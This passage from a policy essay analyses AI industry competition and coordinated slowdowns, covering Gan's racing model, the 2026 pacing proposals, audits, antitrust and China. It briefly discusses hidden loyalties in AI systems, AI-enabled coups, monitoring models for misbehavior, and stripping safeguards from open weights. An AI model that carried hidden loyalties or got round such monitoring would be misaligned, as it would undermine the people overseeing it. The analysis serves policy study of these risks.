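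Rival developers would help with each of these dangers. They could look for hidden loyalties in one another's systems, and a government could buy AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers, as Forethought recommends. This argument is about systems more capable than today's, so it can't be tested against past coups of this kind. Still, the danger does seem greater when one organization has far better AI than everyone else.

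However, several competing companies may not stay evenly matched. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that if AI sped up its own development enough, the first project to build AGI might become, in effect, a world government, no matter how many rivals it had started with. Spreading the technology widely is also risky. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues that as hacking abilities like those of Claude Mythos reach other developers and then open models, a smaller group could disrupt a country at a critical moment.

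*AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided argument against centralization, concedes that having many developers may make it harder to agree on high safety standards. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that concentration also affects how well a government can guide private AI development. Officials can inspect two companies more closely than twenty, but two companies that the country depends on can also put more pressure on officials.

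### Shared mistakes and stolen models

If everyone uses one developer's model, its mistakes affect everyone at once. Suppose each developer's model has a 5% chance per year of a serious hidden flaw. With one developer, there is a 5% chance each year that all users are affected. With four developers of equal size and independent flaws, that chance is less than 1 in 100,000. The average number of users affected is the same, but a country can cope more easily if a quarter of its hospitals lose their software than if all of them do.

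Having more developers increases the risk when one flaw anywhere is enough to harm everyone, because each developer is another possible source of such a flaw. Variety among models does help when a failure harms only the model's own users. Both effects are smaller in practice because the leading developers' models are likely to share some flaws.

Theft resembles a failure that spreads, because a thief needs only one developer's weights. If each of four developers independently has a 10% chance of losing its weights in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 34%. A single project would be safer if its own risk of theft were below 34%. Forethought expects a single project to be harder to steal from, because it would have government help and fewer security systems to defend, but also a more tempting target. A very large project would also have more staff and buildings to protect.

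Whether fewer developers would be safer depends largely on China. Combining all Western computing power could give the United States a longer lead and so more time for safety. But China might centralize in response and try harder to steal model weights, and it would be politically difficult to slow down a project created to beat China. Forethought is unsure whether centralizing would increase or decrease racing between the two countries.

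### Open release

Governments and companies can also change how much a lead is worth without changing the number of developers. If every developer published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and Gan's model predicts that developers would slow down. In practice, developers publish late and withhold much of what they find.

What developers publish makes a difference. Publishing a method for making models safer helps every developer that adopts it and gives criminals little. If the method makes models more capable, publishing it reduces the inventor's lead by speeding up everyone who was behind. Publishing a model's weights does this too, and gives the model to people with no research staff, who can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer can't take the weights back if somebody later discovers a dangerous ability.

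So open release could reduce a leading company's power and the incentive to race, but it could also increase misuse. Economists who worry about concentration tend to support it conditionally. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Neural Network Effects* recommends promoting open-source development "for systems deemed safe". It also suggests public computing centers, common technical standards that let customers switch easily, and closer scrutiny of partnerships that fall short of a merger. These measures help smaller developers compete without giving anyone a dangerous model. But if Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are right, new competitors at the frontier would still make the race riskier.

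The condition is hard to apply, because somebody has to decide which systems are safe. Delaying the release of open-weight models would help. They already trail the leading models by some months in hacking ability, which gives defenders time to fix flaws that the leading models can find. A deliberate delay would have to allow time for those fixes without making the leader's advantage permanent.

### What a merger would have to change

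A merger between AI developers is more likely to make AI safer if the merged company spends the savings on safety. If three companies each spend $10 billion training similar models, they spend $20 billion more than one company would need to. After a merger, that $20 billion could pay for extensive testing or for a model three times as expensive. The company's budget for the following year would show which it chose. Regulators could approve the merger on the condition that the company spends a minimum share of its budget on safety, and then check that it did.

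The effect of having fewer developers also depends on which ones remain. If Anthropic and OpenAI merged, the leader's margin on Artificial Analysis's index would grow by only one point, which alone would hardly change how much time the leader could spend on safety. Pooling their chips and staff might produce a much longer lead, but the merger could also provoke Google, Meta and the Chinese companies into investing more.

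Records of past accidents and near misses could help show where the danger comes from. If most incidents happened at whichever developer was ahead, the leader's safety effort would matter most, and a longer lead would be valuable. If incidents happened just as often at companies further back, merging the leaders would leave much of the danger in place.

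## Whether competing developers can slow down together

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said they would favor slowing AI development if all their rivals did the same. Since then, the heads of the leading developers have endorsed pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. They have not agreed on a common rule that would set a binding limit for every competing developer.

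### The proposals of 2026

In June, Anthropic warned that AI systems might be able to build their own successors within two years. It called on the major developers to slow down or temporarily pause, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). In July, well over a thousand employees of these companies signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development.

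In September, Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones they had then. He argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

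Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed the call. According to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman*, Altman said that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman also supported independent auditors and shared standards but warned against concentrating AI power in a few organizations.

On September 29, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of controls and audits the accord calls for. A company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and misbehavior, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee oversees the results.

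Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Amodei and OpenAI each published a more specific proposal on November 30. Amodei outlined a law that would require developers to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to outside testing, and give evaluators employee-like access. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. The government could block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

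OpenAI wants developers to agree on limits to how far AI can surpass people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI also defends competition, which it says drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. But according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the company argues that cautious developers will fall behind without shared rules.

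OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Perplexity is easy to compute, but reinforcement learning can make a model better at hacking or long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a limit on perplexity could miss some dangerous improvements. OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

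### What short delays achieve

Anthropic has begun to slow down slightly on its own. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

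Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's other research continued during the delay, so the new model can use whatever the company learned in those weeks. If Lifland is right, the delay also hurts Anthropic less than Amodei suggests. The company may lose sales because its next model comes out six weeks later, but its progress toward more capable models will be set back by only a few days.

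Waiting periods have a larger effect. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 37 days. During the wait, research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. The total delay is longer than the wait because slower research also delays each later model.

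Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation. Lifland's estimates also assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. Amodei's rule covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might avoid it by improving its models in many small steps. Even if no developer did this, the proposed wait would gain much less time than the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

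### Gan's model of a common rule

A shared rule could produce a longer delay by limiting research directly. In Gan's model, three developers each spend a fixed share of their computing power on making AI more capable. The critical period starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. The model's numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

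In the model, using a powerful system adds risk every month, and training a stronger one adds risk with every advance because nobody yet knows the new system's properties. Safety research reduces both risks. At the assumed rate, a year of research lowers the danger at every later level of capability by 64%. Developers who go more slowly spend more months at each level, but they also know more when they reach it.

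The cumulative hazard is the hazard rate added up over the whole period. A cumulative hazard of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. A developer will accept another month's delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard enough to make up for what the developer loses by waiting.

A month's delay under a common rule doesn't change who is ahead. It only makes profits arrive a month later, which reduces their value by 0.25% in the model, so the developers accept the delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025.

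A racing developer that delays alone also falls behind its rivals. In the model, a month's head start raises a developer's odds of beating a rival by about 8%, and half of the industry's eventual value goes to the winner. Falling a month behind therefore lowers a developer's expected payoff by another 2.5%, for a total loss of 2.75%. But a developer that delays alone slows only one of the three sources of danger, so it removes only a third of the hazard that a joint delay would. For delaying alone to be worthwhile, a joint delay would have to reduce the hazard by three times 0.0275, or about 0.083.

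The table shows how much the developers slow down when one or both of these problems disappear. The 37 months in the second row follow from Gan's formula.

| Situation | Cut in cumulative hazard needed to justify a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 0.083 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the danger it adds | 0.028 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
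| Speed does not affect who wins | 0.0075 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.0025 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures assume that each developer spends 5% of its computing power on safety. If a common rule also raised that share to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1%.

Solving either problem alone slows the developers greatly. They race so hard because the effects of the two problems multiply. A developer that counts only a third of the danger acts as if every advantage of speed were three times as large.

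### Restraint by one developer, and audits

Anthropic cited "a collective action problem" when it dropped its promise to pause, and Gan's model shows how serious such a problem could be. If one developer in the model cuts its research share to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction a common rule would achieve.

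A milder limit has the same weakness. If one developer cuts its share to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, and if all three do, it falls to 52%. The rivals might not slow down at all. If the prize for winning were smaller, they would respond to the developer's slight slowdown by speeding up.

Gan also concludes that a voluntary promise by all three developers would not hold, because each could gain by speeding up again. But Gan leaves out the threat of renewed racing, which can sustain a slowdown in Fudenberg and Koh's models.

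The White House accord lets every developer choose its own speed, so Gan expects it not to slow the race. Its audits could still lead developers to do more safety work. But as noted earlier, the risk would be 54% even if each developer used a quarter of its computing power for safety, partly because developers would also raise the share they use for capability from 50% to 75%.

Audits could also make the existing safety work more productive. In the model, a 25% improvement would lower the risk from 75% to 66%. The risk would fall to 63% if the developers kept the same speed, but they would speed up because another month's delay would be slightly less useful to them, while they would lose as much by waiting as before.

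Even so, audits would lower the risk in both cases. They may also be necessary for a speed limit, because nobody could enforce one without seeing what happens inside the companies.

### What drives Gan's result

The benefit of waiting comes mostly from the assumption that safety knowledge keeps growing at a steady rate. By the end of the 69 months, this knowledge would make an AI system of a given ability about 80 times less dangerous than after 18 months. Gan sets the rate to match the AI Futures Project's judgment that a strict safety regime would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. If developers learned nothing from safety research, even a common rule would not slow them down.

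Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half of their computing power on making models more capable, then calculates how much a head start must be worth to them for this to make sense. The model therefore isn't evidence of how hard real companies race, but it does show that if they race this hard while the danger is this great, impatience and disregard for one another's safety are not enough to explain it.

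The danger at full speed also matters a great deal. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If that chance is below about 12%, impatience and disregard for rivals would be enough to make developers race at the assumed speed or faster, even without a prize for winning.

The length of the race matters less, at least when Gan increases it. When Gan doubles the length of a full-speed race to 36 months, a common rule extends it to 84 months and lowers the risk to 4%. But if the race takes less than about 13 months, no reward for a head start would make 50% the developers' best choice. The model also ignores the money developers earn from customers during the race and any benefits or harm to outsiders.

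### Antitrust law

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. In his September essay, Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The law firm Crowell & Moring, which Gan cites, says that even the regular meetings the accord calls for might raise antitrust concerns.

Antitrust law allows some cooperation. Gan notes that the Justice Department weighs the benefits of qualifying joint research and standard-setting against the harm to competition. Gan's model supports treating limits on research differently from agreements on prices or output, but it doesn't show that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

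Antitrust officials have good reason to be suspicious when competitors agree to slow down. In the earlier example of Lee and Wilde's patent race, two firms each earned 25% more by doing so, although the invention was safe. Companies may therefore want to slow down together even when their product is safe, so their willingness to slow down is weak evidence that the product is dangerous.

A legal limit on the pace of AI development would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because the government would set it and the companies would only have to obey. But they could still lobby for a limit that suited them.

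### The charge of protecting incumbents

Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Sacks accused Amodei in August of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. In December, Axios reported that Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies use regulation to serve their own interests. The investor Ben Horowitz and the writer Cory Doctorow, a longtime critic of technology monopolies, have also objected that a slowdown would protect established companies. Horowitz's firm invests in technology startups, so it has its own interest in the matter.

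In August, the largest AI companies met with officials at the White House to discuss a voluntary framework for frontier models. Smaller developers complained about being left out and were unhappy that the government kept the rules private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

Rules can also favor large companies because a fixed compliance cost takes up a smaller share of their revenue. If audits and reports cost every developer $100 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.1% of its annual revenue on them, while a company with $1 billion in revenue would spend 10%.

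Fortune reports that Amodei, replying to Sacks, said Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. These exemptions protect small companies that are far from the frontier, but do less for one that is about to challenge the leaders, where new competition would matter most.

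Other parts of Amodei's plan offer a better reply to Sacks's charge. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as wanting states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and as not wanting compliance with a federal law to protect companies from lawsuits. A company trying to shield itself would normally want the opposite, a single national rule that overrides state laws and limits its liability. Anthropic could still benefit from the rest of the plan, however.

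Some critics doubt that Anthropic wants to slow down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that its June call was not "a genuine call to slow down". Fudan University points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public days earlier. Anthropic has since delayed a training run. That is better evidence of sincerity than an essay, but only if the delay hurts the company.

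Whether a slowdown protects the leaders also depends on the kind of limit. If every developer has to slow down by the same proportion, the leader stays ahead. But if developers have to stop at a certain capability level until they can show that going further is safe, those behind can catch up while the leader waits. OpenAI's proposed thresholds could work this way, and Amodei's waiting period would also mostly affect whoever has the strongest new model. The critics' argument is therefore stronger against expensive licensing and audits than against limits like these.

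### Verification

Any limit gives developers a reason to cheat, because research pays off more when rivals are holding back. Under the common rule in Gan's model, each developer spends 0.06% of its computing power on making models more capable. By Gan's formulas, a developer that secretly spent 0.33% would finish about 14 months before its rivals, raising its chance of winning from one-third to nearly 60%. To catch this, inspectors would have to notice that the developer had diverted about a quarter of 1% of its computing power.

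A looser limit is easier to enforce because a developer that broke it would have to hide much more computing power for a smaller advantage. If every developer could spend 5%, one that secretly spent 10% would finish only five months early and have a 42% chance of winning. But if everyone obeyed the 5% limit, the chance of catastrophe would still be 40%, compared with 6% under the stricter rule.

Amodei considers evaluators inside the companies essential for verifying any promise to slow down. They could check which models the researchers were using and what the chips were doing. They would still have to distinguish capability research from safety research, and some work is both. Evaluators who depend on the company for access may be reluctant to report a violation, a conflict of interest that METR acknowledged after its investigation at OpenAI.

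A waiting period is probably easier to verify than a limit on research. An evaluator would need to know when the developer finished training a model and when its researchers first used it, and the developer's computer logs could show both. It would be harder to decide whether the model was improved enough for the rule to apply.

### Developers who do not join

A common rule has to cover any developer that could take the lead. In the summer, Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was no chance of a slowdown because "Elon Musk would never slow down". Musk has since endorsed the September call and signed the accord, but neither required him to slow down.

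Developers just behind the frontier pose a similar problem. Gould and Bostock expect a 60-day wait to cause a delay of 126 days, which is about as long as the four months by which open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in early 2026. The followers might slow down too, since they learn from the leaders' models and copy their methods. But some would probably catch up, and a rule that applied only to today's leaders would then no longer cover the whole frontier.

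A law could instead apply to any developer whose models pass a certain level of capability. That would cover new American competitors as well as today's leaders. It would not cover developers abroad unless their governments adopted the same rule or the developers needed something America controls, such as advanced chips.

### China

Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to seek safety agreements with China while continuing to restrict exports of advanced chips, and he welcomes a new hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Amodei supports three bills for this purpose.

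Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years and that America's lead is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

Gan's model shows why the length of the lead matters. If a common rule among American developers could add no more than 12 months, it could at best extend the critical period from 18 months to 30 and lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. That is about two-fifths of the reduction developers could achieve with unlimited time. Much of the rest would depend on an agreement with China or a longer lead.

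In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that would halt dangerous advances but leave people free to use current AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* interprets Anthropic's June statement as a call for something similar, multilateral arms control. Inspection would be harder between countries than within one, because governments would not readily give foreign inspectors the access that Amodei wants for evaluators.

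Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing would be a mistake for either country. Besides the danger of losing control of AI, they warn that a race could make nuclear war more likely, because a country that feared permanent domination might threaten or attack its rival before the rival could win the race. They think cooperation, perhaps combined with carefully designed deterrence, would bring most of the benefits that supporters of a race expect, at much less risk.

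Their argument requires both governments to recognize the danger to themselves, but not to be altruistic. If China's AI+ plan, which does not mention AGI, reflects the government's priorities, American developers may have more time to slow down than talk of a race suggests. But a government that isn't trying to build AGI may see little reason to negotiate a treaty about it, and Chinese companies could keep advancing to win customers.
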